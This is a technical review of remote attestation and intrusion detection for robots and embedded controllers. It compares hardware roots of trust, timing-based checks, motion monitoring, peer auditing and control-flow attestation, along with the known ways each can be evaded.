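| Required property | What an intruder could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Only the attestation program can read the key | Copy the key and compute a clean report |
| The program leaves no trace of the key behind | Recover the key from leftover data in memory |
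| Nobody can change the program | Make it reveal the key |
| Nothing can interrupt the program | Move malicious code to a part of memory already checked |
| The program always starts at its first instruction | Skip the instruction that blocks interruptions |

They argue that these five properties are enough if the program has no bugs and nobody attacks the hardware. SMART's circuits enforce the first by checking which instruction the processor is executing. If code outside the ROM tries to read the key, the chip resets and erases its working memory.

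Even so, SMART contained a mistake. Its designers assumed that the instruction to block interruptions takes effect at once. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, found a short delay during which an intruder might obtain the key. They then designed VRASED, a similar scheme with a mathematical proof that the circuits and the attestation program work together as intended. They state each requirement as a rule in temporal logic, which describes how a system may change over time. In simplified form, the rule for the key is:

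$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{key read} \wedge \text{attestation program not running} \rightarrow \text{reset})$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means the statement holds at every moment. A program called a model checker tests such rules against every state the circuit can reach. Further proofs show that the rules together give secure attestation. The result holds only if the processor follows its specification and the compiler translates the code correctly.

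It also depends, like SMART, on nobody tampering with the hardware. El Defrawy and colleagues consider physical attacks improbable in places with restricted access, such as factories and utility stations, but a delivery robot waiting alone on a pavement is easier to reach.

The check can also be too slow to run while a robot is moving. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues report in their 2024 overview, *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices*, that VRASED takes about one second to check 8 kB of program memory on a microcontroller running at 8 MHz. Nothing may interrupt the check during that second. If a motor controller on such a chip normally corrected its motor 1,000 times a second, it would miss 1,000 corrections, and a walking robot would probably fall. Operators would have to run the check while the robot was parked.

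An extension called RATA shortens the check to about 50 milliseconds. Its circuits keep a record, which software cannot alter, of whenever anything modifies the program memory. If an earlier check has already established the contents, the controller only has to prove that nothing has changed since. RATA can therefore also reveal malicious code that arrived after one check and erased itself before the next, which VRASED alone would miss. The controller would still miss fifty corrections during the check, which may be too many for a leg that is carrying weight.

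DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, works without a full scan of memory on request. It gives a device a different secret for each version of its software. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines the calculation, which combines a secret unique to the device with the hash of the first code that the device measures:

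$$\text{device identifier} = F(\text{device secret},\, H(\text{first measured code}))$$

$F$ is a one-way function, so software that receives the identifier cannot recover the device secret from it. On chips that follow Android's *Device Identifier Composition Engine*, the program in ROM typically reads the secret from fuses that the chipmaker set during production. Each layer of software then computes a new secret for the layer above it and erases its own secret before handing over control, as Electronic Design's *Establishing Unique Identity and Security for Cost-Sensitive Embedded Products* describes.

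If a joint controller derives its signing key from a secret that depends on its firmware, altering the firmware gives it a different key at the next start, and it can no longer sign as the unmodified controller did. The altered firmware cannot recover the old key because the layer below has already erased the data needed to derive it. A legitimate update also changes the key, so the verifier has to expect the new one.

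The Trusted Computing Group intends DICE for programmable components without access to a TPM, which include many of a robot's controllers. But DICE needs a protected secret and fixed code in the chip, and SMART and VRASED need changes to the processor's circuits. An operator therefore cannot add these protections to existing controllers with a software update, though a manufacturer can choose suitable chips for its next robot.

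### Trials on robots

Song and colleagues designed an attestation exchange for the DotBot swarm that sends the evidence within the handshake a robot already performs when it joins the network, so no separate exchange with the verifier is needed. The handshake follows EDHOC, a compact protocol that lets two devices authenticate each other and agree on encryption keys, and its messages have room for extra data. The robot first lists the types of evidence it can produce. The network selects one type and replies with that choice and a random number. In its next message, the robot sends a token containing the hash of its firmware, protected by a signature or a keyed checksum.

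The choice of protocol matters on small radios. Song and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which EDHOC took about a seventh as long to transmit as DTLS 1.3, a common alternative, and reduced energy use by a factor of 2.79.

The paper's benchmark times of roughly three-quarters of a second on the two DotBot chips cover only the hashing, not the signature, the radio messages or the verifier's decision. The paper also does not explain what would prevent altered firmware from hashing a clean copy of the original. Without something like SMART's protected key, the token could carry a valid signature over a false measurement.

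The hashing time seems tolerable because Song and colleagues expect each robot to attest only a few times in its life. But a robot altered the day after it joined might then go unchecked for months.

In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (2026), Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues at Texas A&M University added a TPM to a TurtleBot3 Burger, a larger but still small wheeled robot for research and teaching. Its main computer is a Raspberry Pi 4B. The robot has to prove that it contains a registered TPM before it joins the network. This check delayed its start-up by 314 milliseconds.

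The delay is for an identity check. In describing the design, Gonzales and colleagues say the platform also evaluates hashes in the system's registers, which would be a software check. But they do not report which programs the robot measured or what reference values they used, and none of their four experiments involved altered software. Their summary lists impersonation, cloned robots and unregistered devices as the threats the TPM addresses. The trial therefore shows that a TPM can identify a TurtleBot3 without much delay, but it did not test whether the TPM can detect changed software on that robot.

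All four experiments attacked the network. In the most relevant one, a computer between the controller and the robot replaced the speed commands as they passed. Comparing the robot's files with a baseline would not have revealed the attack, because the robot's software was correctly executing false commands. Gonzales and colleagues detected the attack by adding small random delays between commands and checking whether the pattern of delays arrived intact. They report detecting it in 20 out of 20 trials, and correctly finding no attack in 19 out of 20 trials without one. The number of trials is small, but the method can detect commands changed in transit, which software attestation does not.

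In *Securing Robots*, a doctoral thesis on ROS, Rivera (2021) uses "external system verification" to mean detecting false sensor data, network attacks and attacks by one system on another, rather than comparing software with a factory record. His detector for laser scanners learns to compress and reconstruct normal readings, and it raises an alarm when the reconstruction differs too much from the original. It could detect strange data caused by a light shone into the scanner or by altered software inside it, but it would not identify which program had changed.

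In his summary, Rivera reports a true positive rate of 99% and a false negative rate of 10% for this detector. On the usual definitions these should add up to 100%, so one is probably mislabelled, and the real rate of missed attacks is unclear. His ROS-Immunity system combines a firewall for robot messages with tools that search for security flaws. In trials with a self-driving car, a swarm and two assembly lines, it increased each robot's power use by 7 to 18%. Its false positive rate was typically 8% and at worst 17%. Such a system would give an operator many more alerts than a hash comparison with an up-to-date baseline, including alerts for kinds of attack that the comparison cannot detect.

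### Controllers without a root of trust

A warehouse robot might have a main computer that has a TPM and uses IMA, but motor, sensor and battery controllers with no protected key. The verifier can then confirm that the main computer has the correct kernel, ROS 2 programs and neural networks, but it can confirm almost nothing about the other chips.

The main computer can request a hash of a motor controller's firmware, but that same firmware computes the hash. Altered firmware could return the factory's hash, which the main computer would then include in a report with a valid TPM signature. The altered firmware could also drive the wheels at 1 metre per second when commanded to drive at 0.5, and report 0.5 back. The main computer might detect this from how quickly shelves pass in its laser scans, but only if its software compares the speed estimated from the scans with the speed the controller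 reports.

A scanner with altered firmware could delete a person from its data before sending the data to the main computer. ROS 2's security functions would not reveal this. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) explains that they authenticate and encrypt messages that have entered the communication system, but do not establish whether the data match the robot's physical surroundings. The navigation program would therefore receive the false scan under a valid certificate. Similarly, an altered battery controller might report a healthy temperature while the cells overheated. In both cases, every file on the main computer would match the baseline.

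Manufacturers could close part of this gap by storing the controllers' firmware on the main computer and loading it each time the robot starts. Linux already does this for some attached devices, including many Wi-Fi chips, and IMA can measure the firmware file before the device receives it. The method fails if somebody has altered the small permanent program that accepts the new firmware, since that program could keep the old code and report success.

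A stronger solution is for each controller to produce its own evidence, which the main computer collects as the lead attester in the composite arrangement described in RFC 9334. The Keylime project expects computers to authenticate their hardware components more often as manufacturers adopt SPDM, a protocol that lets a computer request a component's identity and measurements. Motor and battery controllers would need protected keys before their responses could be trusted. On a robot with a dozen separately controlled joints, a signed report from the main computer alone covers one of at least thirteen processors, so an auditor should ask for a list of the parts that supplied no evidence.

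## What if the robot has no trusted hardware to report honestly?

Without trusted hardware, an auditor needs evidence that is hard for altered software to fake. The auditor can time the robot's answers, read its storage with other equipment, or watch what it does. Asking the robot for a hash is not enough, because altered software can return the factory hash, and many robots already at work lack protected measuring code of the kind that SMART and VRASED provide. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and became public in 2010, hid altered controller code from engineers.

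### Asking for random files

*Random file request for software attestation* (Malkhasyan, Wong and Roberts, 2015), a Microsoft patent, describes a simple way for a server to check a robot's software. The server holds the locations and hashes of files known to be on each robot when it left the factory or received its last authorised update. When the robot starts, or at intervals, the server picks one of these files at random and sends the robot the file's location and a random number. The robot hashes the file and returns the hash and the number. If either is wrong, or the response is late, the server can restrict the robot's movement.

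This would catch a crude change, such as the patent's own example of swapping the hard drive for one with a different operating system. It is weak against small changes. Suppose the server lists 10,000 files and an intruder has altered one. Each request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking that file, so at one request a day the server would need about 19 years for an even chance of finding it. The server also never checks files that the intruder added.

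More frequent checks would not help against an intruder who had stored the correct hashes in advance. In the patent's claims, the random number is sent alongside the hash, not mixed into it, so the correct hash for each file stays the same until the next update. With 32-byte hashes, altered software could store all 10,000 in 320 kB and look up the one it needed. In one version of the time limit, the robot itself supplies the timestamp for its response.

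### Timing the answer

Timing-based attestation asks for a calculation that altered software can complete correctly only by taking longer. In SWATT, an early scheme of this kind, the verifier sends a random number, and the device uses it to generate an unpredictable sequence of memory locations. The device computes a checksum over the contents of those locations. The verifier knows what the memory should contain, so it can do the same calculation. It also measures the time $t$ until the answer arrives:

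$$\text{pass if and only if the checksum is correct and } t \le t_{\max}$$

An intruder who has altered part of the memory can still produce the right checksum by keeping a copy of the original bytes elsewhere. But the altered software then has to check at every step whether the next location was changed and, if so, read the copy instead. The intruder cannot do this work in advance because they do not know the order in which the locations will be read. Each check takes very little time, but the checksum has so many steps that the delays add up.

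According to Surminski's *Securing Embedded Devices with Remote Attestation* (2024), this works only if the intruder cannot speed up the processor or add memory. The verifier must also fill all empty memory with random data, which is hard to compress, leaving no room for a clean copy. The checksum program must be the fastest one possible, since anyone who finds a faster one gains time to cheat. Surminski reports that Castelluccia and colleagues found a faster version of SWATT's program and showed that it undermined the scheme.

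A timed check for larger computers was also defeated. Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, in *Pioneer*, built it for an Intel Pentium IV Xeon processor and used it to detect rootkits, malware that hides inside the operating system. Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi note in *Conqueror* that researchers later found ways to defeat Pioneer. One was to make the processor's internal address tables disagree, so that the checksum could read a clean copy of the code while the processor ran a different one. Pioneer also did not account for an intruder who controls a hypervisor, a layer of software underneath the operating system. *Practical analysis framework for software-based attestation scheme* describes the design of such protocols as error-prone, and the history of SWATT and Pioneer supports that.

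### How network delay hides the difference

Surminski timed a repeated hash of a device's memory on an ESP32, a cheap two-core chip common in household gadgets, and then timed the results as they arrived over Wi-Fi in a busy office. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical case in which altered software makes every round of hashing 10% slower.

| Rounds of hashing | Time on the chip | Arrival over Wi-Fi, unmodified device | Arrival over Wi-Fi, altered device |
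|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 ms | 125–330 ms | 135–340 ms |
| 100 | 1,000 ms | 1,020–1,219 ms | 1,120–1,319 ms |
| 200 | 2,000 ms | 2,010–2,180 ms | 2,210–2,380 ms |

With ten rounds, the altered device needs 110 milliseconds and an unaltered one needs 100. A verifier connected by a short cable would notice the difference, because the time on the chip hardly varies. Over Wi-Fi, response times from unaltered devices vary by about 200 milliseconds (Surminski's text gives 110 to 303 milliseconds, slightly different from his table), so the extra 10 is too small to stand out. A limit of 330 milliseconds would let nearly every altered device pass, while a limit of 135 would fail nearly every unaltered one, since their average response takes 228.

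Increasing the number of rounds to 200 would keep the two ranges from overlapping. But a cleverer intruder might slow the calculation by only 1%, and the check would then have to last about 20 seconds for the delay to stand out from the same variation. SWATT interrupts a device's normal work while it runs, so a robot would have to be parked for that long.

A longer check also doesn't prevent a compromised robot from getting outside help. Timing-based schemes have no protected key, so the verifier cannot tell which machine did the calculation, and the robot could forward the challenge to a faster computer that holds a clean copy of the software. *Remote Attestation*, a literature review (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020), lists among the usual assumptions that the device communicates with nothing else during the check and has a direct, one-hop link to the verifier. *ASSURED* (Asokan, Nyman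 and colleagues, 2018) concludes that timing-based methods are unsuitable for realistic settings such as the Internet. That objection does not rule out a timing-based check by a technician who plugs a laptop directly into a parked robot and shields its radio.

### RealSWATT

*RealSWATT*, by Surminski, Niesler and colleagues, redesigns the check for machines that cannot stop working and that communicate over ordinary Wi-Fi. It runs the check on a second processor core, which many small devices have and barely use. The check hashes the device's code and settings over and over, feeding each result into the next round. Each step of the hash function needs the result of the step before it, so an intruder who took over both cores could not finish any sooner.

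The other change removes the gap between one check and the next. On the test device, a run of 100 rounds takes one second. The verifier sends the next random number about 750 milliseconds after the previous one, and the number waits in a queue until the current run ends. The device can then start the next run immediately, however slow the network is.

A network delay makes one report late, but the delay from a slower calculation grows with every run. A device that took 1% longer for each one-second run would be 200 milliseconds behind after twenty runs, which is as much as the full variation Surminski measured over Wi-Fi for runs of that length.

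Constant checking also makes it hard for an intruder to put the original files back just before each check. One check takes 10 milliseconds, but erasing a single sector of the ESP32 board's flash memory takes about 50.

Surminski tried the scheme on a syringe pump, which has to inject medicine at exact intervals, and also installed it on a smart plug, a smoke detector and a light bulb. In the main test, he broke into the pump through an insecure settings interface and changed the dose. This changed the hash of the settings, and the verifier raised an alarm. The check increased the pump's average current from 46.2 to 46.8 milliamps. Like a robot, the pump has to run a motor on time, but testing one kind of attack on one pump doesn't show how often the check would miss attacks or raise false alarms.

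RealSWATT assumes that a device cannot get outside help in answering its challenges. For this to hold, a gateway has to stop devices from sending their challenges to the Internet, and the verifier has to keep every other device on the local network equally busy. A warehouse where staff bring their own laptops would not meet the second condition. The scheme also would not suit a motor controller with only one core.

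### Reading the storage with other equipment

An auditor can check the robot's files without using its operating system. The auditor switches the robot off, removes its disk or memory card, connects that to a trusted computer and copies every byte into a single image file. The trusted computer then hashes the files in the image and compares the hashes with the baseline. If the memory chip is fixed to the circuit board, a technician may be able to attach a reader to its pins instead. The robot's software is not running, so it cannot substitute clean files for altered ones. The auditor must still trust the disk itself, which has a small controller with its own firmware.

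An image proves what the storage contained when the auditor copied it. It would reveal the kind of implant in the start-up routine that Makris warned about, or a script planted on a G1 EDU if the intruder had not yet deleted it. Like any check of stored files, it would miss an intrusion that exists only in memory. An image of the main computer's disk also does not cover the joint controllers.

The main drawback is downtime. Copying 64 GB at 100 MB per second takes about 11 minutes, but opening the robot, closing it and checking that it still moves correctly may take far longer. If the whole job takes two hours, a fleet of 50 robots would take one technician 100 hours. That is too much to do every week, but a technician could reasonably check a few robots picked at random, or one that has already failed a quicker check.

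Encryption can make the image useless to an auditor who lacks the key. Manufacturers encrypt storage so that a thief cannot read it, and the encrypted contents look like random data. As with the G1's scrambled settings, comparing two robots' images does not help if each robot has its own key. On some machines, a TPM releases the key only to approved start-up software on that machine, so reading the disk elsewhere requires a recovery key, which the manufacturer or owner may hold. If neither does, the auditor has to let the robot decrypt its own files, which means trusting the software under suspicion.

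Many small controllers keep their firmware inside the processor chip, so there is no separate storage to remove. Technicians read these chips through a debug port, a set of contacts for programming and testing them. Manufacturers often lock this port before shipping, to stop competitors from copying the firmware and intruders from replacing it. On many chips, unlocking the port erases the firmware, along with any evidence of tampering. The operator could still install a fresh copy from the factory, which would put the controller into a known state but would not show whether anyone had altered the old firmware.

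### A reader that stays attached

A wired reader can also work while the robot is running, if the robot has been prepared for it. Surminski's DMA'n'Play does this on a Crazyflie 2.1, a small commercial drone. The drone's direct memory access (DMA) unit, a part of the chip that copies memory to a port without involving the main processor, sends selected memory to an external device in an endless loop. That device checks each value against a rule, such as a fixed number, a list of permitted values or a range.

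In the test, Surminski used the drone's remote-control channel to change the settings of its state estimator, the program that works out its position and movement from sensor data. Such a change can alter how the drone flies without altering its navigation program. The external device raised an alarm immediately. This attack might not have shown up in an offline image, because the changed values were in working memory.

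The drone's software sets up the DMA unit at start-up and then drops its permission to change it. An intruder who breaks in later over the radio therefore cannot redirect the stream, though someone who had replaced the firmware before start-up presumably could. The method suits a robot whose owner installs it while the software is known to be good, but is of little use for examining a robot already under suspicion. Like the pump test, the drone test was a demonstration on one device, too small to yield an error rate.

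### Comparing movement with a model

An auditor can check whether the robot moves as it would under the intended controller, instead of inspecting its software. This needs a model that predicts the robot's next movement from its current state and its orders. At each moment, the auditor calculates the error $r_t$, the size of the difference between the predicted and measured movements. The measurement should come from something outside the robot, such as a camera on the warehouse ceiling, because altered software can falsify the robot's own records.

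Raising an alarm at every large error would not work. Suppose the errors of a healthy robot follow a normal distribution and the alarm sounds whenever one exceeds three standard deviations. That happens by chance in 0.27% of readings. At ten readings a second, one healthy robot would set off about 97 false alarms an hour. A common remedy is to add up the errors and subtract a fixed allowance $b$ each time:

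$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + r_t - b)$$

The alarm sounds only when errors last long enough to push $S_t$ past a chosen limit, and $S_t$ falls again after a brief error. But an intruder who keeps every error below the allowance $b$ will never trigger the alarm. If the allowance for a cart's speed is 0.05 metres per second, altered software could drive the cart 0.04 metres per second too fast indefinitely. A smaller allowance would catch more tampering but cause more false alarms from worn wheels, heavy loads and wet floors.

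This comparison can detect tampering that no file check covers, such as a changed calibration value, and it needs no help from the manufacturer if the auditor can build the model from a robot known to be good. It cannot show whether any file changed, or which one. It also misses altered software that has not yet affected the robot's behavior. An auditor can provoke a reaction instead of waiting for one. *RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Franceschelli and colleagues on "motion probes", in which some robots in a group briefly depart from their normal movements to see whether the others respond as they should.

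### Power use and radio emissions

A processor draws slightly different amounts of current for different instructions, and the changing current produces a faint electromagnetic field. An auditor can record the current or the field from an untouched robot while it performs a fixed task, such as starting up, and later compare a suspect robot's signal with the recording. The auditor's equipment takes the measurement, so the suspect software cannot simply report a false result.

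The comparison can only detect changes in code that runs during the recording, so a recording of start-up might miss a planted program that waits for a button press. Temperature, ageing and small differences between chips also alter the signal. A robot's motors can drown out the processor's signal, so the auditor would probably have to turn them off, open the robot and place a probe close to the chip. Every legitimate update requires a new reference recording. The same approach extends to neural networks, whose calculations also leave patterns in a chip's power use.

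### Robots that audit one another

RoboRebound, which Gandhi and colleagues presented at EuroSys in 2025, lets robots in a group check one another's decisions. It needs some trusted hardware, but only two very simple chips on each robot. One is between the sensors and the main computer, and the other is between the main computer and the motors and radio. Each chip passes data along and keeps a running hash of it, much as a TPM extends a register. The main computer keeps the full log and cannot change an entry without creating a mismatch with the hashes.

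Every few seconds a robot sends the latest part of its log to several neighbours. Each neighbour runs a copy of the control program from the last agreed state, using the recorded sensor readings and messages as input. If the resulting commands match those in the log, the neighbour issues a token, a short message that only the trusted chips can produce. The audit in effect compares the robot's decisions with those of the intended controller, but it doesn't inspect the program's files.

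To withstand up to $f$ compromised robots, the chip in front of the motors requires recent tokens from $f+1$ different neighbours, so at least one must come from an honest robot. With $f = 3$, it requires tokens from four neighbours. A robot that cannot collect enough goes into a safe mode, which may mean cutting power to its motors. A compromised robot cannot avoid safe mode by refusing audits or driving out of range, because its old tokens expire.

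Gandhi and colleagues tested detection only in simulation, using 25 robots placed in an area 100 metres square and moving as a flock to a destination. After 15 seconds, one robot began sending false positions in the names of the others. Without RoboRebound, the honest robots acted as if their path were blocked and stayed away from the destination. With it, the compromised robot soon failed its audits and shut down, and the others reached roughly the same positions as they would have without an attack.

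No honest robot went into safe mode in any of the simulations, which included flocks of up to 324 robots. This is encouraging evidence that false alarms are rare, though simulated radios and sensors fail in fewer ways than real ones. The only evidence on missed attacks is the single example, which Gandhi and colleagues offer as an illustration and not as proof of security.

They also built the two chips into SecBot, a wheeled laboratory robot, to test whether cheap parts could handle the work. Each chip cost about €3 and ran fewer than 150 lines of code. In the worst case they calculated, the work used 17% of the motor-side chip's capacity and 6% of the sensor-side chip's.

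A compromised robot can still do harm before its tokens run out. Gandhi and colleagues say that the grocery company Ocado's warehouse robots move at 8 metres per second, so one could travel 32 metres in the four seconds between audits in the simulation. Operators would have to keep robots well apart or audit them more often.

The replay works only if the control program always gives the same output for the same input. Small chips would also have trouble processing a laser scanner's data fast enough. Like a file comparison, the audit misses any flaw or backdoor that the factory shipped in the control program.

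## Can a robot pass the check and still be under an attacker's control?

A robot can pass the check while an attacker controls it. The attacker may have altered the software after the last check and restored it before the next one, or may be misusing software that never changed. In either case, every measurement can be accurate, correctly signed and equal to its reference value. Researchers have designed methods to detect both kinds of intrusion but tested most of them on single circuit boards running small programs. Of the systems described here, only DIAT, which is for machines that share data, has flown on drones.

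### Intrusions between two checks

As De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues point out, a report describes a robot's software only at the moment of measurement, so it would miss malicious software that erased itself before the next check.

The chance of catching such an intrusion depends on how long it lasts and how often the robot measures itself. Suppose that an intrusion lasts $d$ minutes, that measurements come every $T$ minutes, and that the intruder cannot predict when. Then:

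$$P(\text{caught}) = \min(1,\ d/T)$$

Hourly measurements have a one in six chance of catching a 10-minute intrusion, since it spans 10 of the 60 minutes between measurements. Over four such intrusions at unrelated times, the chance of catching at least one would be about 52%, since $1 - (5/6)^4 \approx 0.52$. Measuring every 10 minutes would catch every intrusion of that length.

Ordinarily, more measurements also mean more requests from the verifier. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, in *ERASMUS*, separate the two. The device measures itself on a schedule and stores the results, and the verifier collects them when convenient. Each record $M_t$ contains the time $t$, a hash of the memory at that time, and a checksum of both:

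$$M_t = \big(t,\ H(\text{memory}_t),\ \mathrm{MAC}_K(t, H(\text{memory}_t))\big)$$

Here MAC is a keyed checksum, and only the protected measuring code can read the key $K$. The records can be in ordinary memory. An intruder could delete them but not forge replacements, so the verifier would notice they were missing. Because each record includes a plain hash of the memory, the verifier needs only a stored reference value, whereas in SMART it needs the firmware itself.

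Suppose a warehouse robot measures a controller every hour and uploads its records while it charges each night. If the 10 a.m. record has an unknown hash, the operator learns that the controller was carrying different software at that time, even if it is clean by evening. The operator finds out only at night, but would find out sooner if the records were collected more often. Measuring more often also catches shorter intrusions. The robot needs enough storage to keep every record until it is collected, because ERASMUS overwrites the oldest record when its slots are full.

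The one-in-six figure no longer holds if the intruder knows the schedule. Carpent and colleagues therefore suggest using the secret key to generate irregular intervals, for example between 30 and 90 minutes. Only the protected code may read the timer, and no software may change the clock that timestamps the records.

RATA, the extension of VRASED that records changes to program memory, can detect a change made between measurements even if it has since been undone. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues describe a version for devices without a clock. If program memory has changed since the last check, the circuits store the verifier's new challenge where software cannot alter it. The verifier knows when it issued each challenge, so it can tell between which two checks the latest change happened. An hourly check would therefore always reveal a 10-minute intrusion that altered program memory. On a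 robot's main computer, IMA's list of opened files can also reveal some of what happened between checks.

### Measuring a robot that is moving

Frequent measurement takes up little of a controller's time. VRASED takes about one second to measure 8 kB of program memory, so running it every 10 minutes would take about 144 seconds a day, or 0.17% of the time. But nothing may interrupt a measurement, and a wheel or leg might need new motor commands throughout that second.

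ERASMUS solves only part of this problem. The device does no cryptography when it hands over its records, so an operator can collect them from a moving robot. Carpent and colleagues built two prototypes and found that collection was appreciably faster than attestation on request. However, taking a measurement still stops other work on the designs they used. An operator could schedule measurements for when the robot is parked, but an intruder could then predict them, and none would take place during working hours. Irregular intervals make the timing hard for an intruder to predict, but the motion program cannot prepare for the interruption because it is not allowed to read the timer either.

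Other designs let urgent work interrupt protected code. *DIAT* (Abera, Bahmani and colleagues, 2019) describes how one of them, TyTAN, does this. Before other code runs, TyTAN saves the interrupted program's state in a protected region and clears the processor's registers, so that no secrets leak. But if somebody altered already-measured memory during the pause, the finished hash would not reflect the change. A designer who allows pauses therefore also has to keep the program memory from changing until the measurement ends.

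### A robotic arm that misuses its own program

More frequent measurements do not help if the stored code never changes, as in the Bluetooth attack on the G1 EDU that overwrote a running service's memory. *OAT* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a robotic arm. The arm's program repeatedly receives a command from a remote controller, reads a sensor that shows whether the arm is ready, and calls the function for that command with the supplied parameters, such as a target position. A bug in the code that reads the sensor lets malformed input overwrite the command held in memory.

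The hash of the arm's program still matches its reference value when an attacker exploits the bug. The attacker can make the arm run a different function from the one ordered, or change only the position, so that the program runs its usual instructions but moves the arm to the wrong place. Security researchers call the second case a data-only attack. The arm can still report success, and the controller may then order other arms to carry out the next step.

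### Recording the path through a program

Control-flow attestation gives the verifier evidence of the order in which a program's instructions ran. Engineers divide the program into blocks and draw a control-flow graph, which has an arrow wherever one block may lead to another. In Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, the device updates a hash at each step, much as a TPM extends a register:

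$$\text{new hash} = H(\text{old hash},\ \text{block just executed})$$

Suppose block A can lead to B or C, and both lead to D. The program then has two legitimate paths, A–B–D and A–C–D, and two legitimate final hashes. If an attacker forces a jump from B to C, the final hash matches neither. The two legitimate hashes also differ, so the verifier can tell if the program went through C when its orders should have led it through B.

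A loop would produce a different final hash for every number of repetitions, so C-FLAT hashes each distinct path through the loop separately and reports how often the program took it. In a test on a syringe pump, the number of repetitions determined the dose, so the verifier could detect that somebody had changed the dose in memory even though the pump had followed a permitted path. The verifier also detected an injection that nobody had ordered and a faked key press, though detecting the key press required knowing that nobody had touched the key.

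The pump's program had 13,000 instructions and 332 arrows in its graph. It ran on a Raspberry Pi 2 without an operating system, and the measuring code was in TrustZone. Reports were at most 1,527 bytes long. Attestation added 2.4 seconds of processing to a 1-millilitre dose, a negligible delay if the dose takes an hour.

A robot's joint controller would have much less time to spare. In a second test, on a soldering iron's temperature controller, C-FLAT added 237 microseconds to each control cycle. A motor controller running 1,000 cycles a second has 1,000 microseconds per cycle, so a similar delay would take up nearly a quarter of that time. The verifier doesn't have to request a report on every run, but the added instructions stay in the program and still slow it down. On the pump, 20 to 28% of the overhead remained with attestation off.

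### Checking the data as well

C-FLAT could reveal that the robotic arm had run the wrong function. It might not reveal a wrong position, because the arm's program may follow the same path whatever the position. OAT adds a check on the data. Whenever the program legitimately writes an important variable, extra instructions save a copy in TrustZone. Whenever the program reads the variable, they compare it with the copy:

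$$\text{value read} = \text{value last legitimately written}$$

If the controller ordered a movement to 40 centimetres and the attacker has since changed the distance to 90, the comparison fails. The compiler (the tool that turns source code into a program) automatically includes variables that decide which branch the program takes in this comparison, but a programmer has to mark others, such as the arm's target position.

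OAT also records the path differently, storing one bit for each yes-or-no branch and the destination of each jump whose target the program computes while running. Function returns are so frequent that OAT combines them into one hash. The verifier follows the recorded branches through the control-flow graph and recomputes the hash along the way, so it does not need a list of every permitted path.

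Sun and colleagues tested OAT on five small programs, using a HiKey development board with a more powerful processor than many embedded devices have. Operations took 2.7% longer on average. The average report was 248 bytes long, and the verifier needed 1.89 seconds to check it. The two programs closest to robotics showed how much the results can vary:

| Program | Time without OAT | Time with OAT | Report |
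|---|---|---|---|
| Remote movement controller | 10.01 s | 10.13 s | 913 bytes |
| Rover motor controller | 2.55 s | 2.66 s | 10 bytes |

A delay of about 0.1 seconds is small for an operation that lasts several seconds, but too long for a controller keeping a humanoid upright. To test detection, the researchers put bugs into the programs and exploited them to redirect execution, corrupt an important variable and trigger an unintended operation. OAT's reports revealed all three attacks. These tests show that the mechanism works, but they are too few to estimate how often it would miss an attack.

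### Drones that rely on one another's data

Compromised software on one robot can endanger the robots working with it. Abera, Bahmani and colleagues give the example of three drones flying side by side on a search. If one has to move sideways to avoid an obstacle, it needs to know where its neighbour is. An attacker who controls the neighbour's software could make it send a false position with a valid signature.

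In DIAT, a drone sends its data together with evidence of how its software produced them. A monitor traces which parts of the software handled the data, and DIAT records the control flow only in those parts. It counts how often the program followed each arrow in its control-flow graph instead of storing the whole sequence. The receiving drone checks that the graph contains every arrow used and that the counts are plausible. The counts do not show the order in which the program took different paths inside a loop.

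The DIAT prototype runs in PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, on a Pixhawk flight controller. Calculating a GPS position involved only one of the 13 running software modules. That module took 22,249 steps along only 173 different arrows, so the report needed 2.8 kB instead of about 178 kB. The sender still took 835 milliseconds to produce the report, and the receiver took 849 milliseconds to check it. Two drones approaching each other at a combined 10 metres per second would be about 17 metres closer by the time the check finished.

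Recording all 13 modules would have taken almost 40 seconds, so leaving out irrelevant ones makes a large difference for GPS data but almost none for the battery's status, which involved 12 of the 13. The Pixhawk's processor lacked the hardware that DIAT needs to isolate modules from one another, so the measurements show DIAT's overhead but not how well it would withstand an attack on that board. The researchers demonstrated DIAT on several drones flying in formation and tested larger groups only in simulation.

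An autopilot could instead stop any program that departs from its control-flow graph, but doing this in flight might crash the drone. With DIAT, the other drones can ignore data from the compromised drone and exclude it from the group.

The table below applies these methods to the robotic arm. The answers are inferences from how each method works, because nobody has tested all of them on the same machine.

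| What happens to the arm | File hash | C-FLAT | OAT | DIAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program makes a jump that its graph does not allow | Not detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The program runs a permitted function that nobody ordered | Not detected | Detected if the verifier knows the order | Detected if the verifier knows the order | Detected if the verifier knows the order |
| The right function runs with a changed position | Not detected | Only if the path or a loop count changes | Detected if the position is a marked variable | Only if the path or a loop count changes |
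| The sensor supplies a false but well-formed reading | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

### Getting the evidence out

A compromised robot may refuse to send its report. The verifier would then stop trusting the robot, but the operator would not learn what had happened or which bug to fix. In *TRACES*, Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues (2024) designed a system that keeps trying to deliver the report. They call this runtime auditing.

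TRACES puts its controlling code in TrustZone, where the robot's ordinary software cannot change it. This code takes over the processor when an operation ends, the log is full or a timer runs out. It sends the log and a hash of the program to the verifier, resending the message if the network loses it. The ordinary software cannot continue until the verifier replies. If the verifier finds an attack, it can order the controlling code to freeze the device, or to disable or erase the compromised program.

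The prototype ran on an STM32L552, a microcontroller with an ARM Cortex-M33 processor. For eight small programs, the logs ranged from 56 to 12,900 bytes, and TRACES added roughly 12.5 to 268 milliseconds between the verifier's request and the final report. Without TRACES, the programs took at most 1.2 milliseconds. Sending the reports took most of the total time, so programs with long logs took longest.

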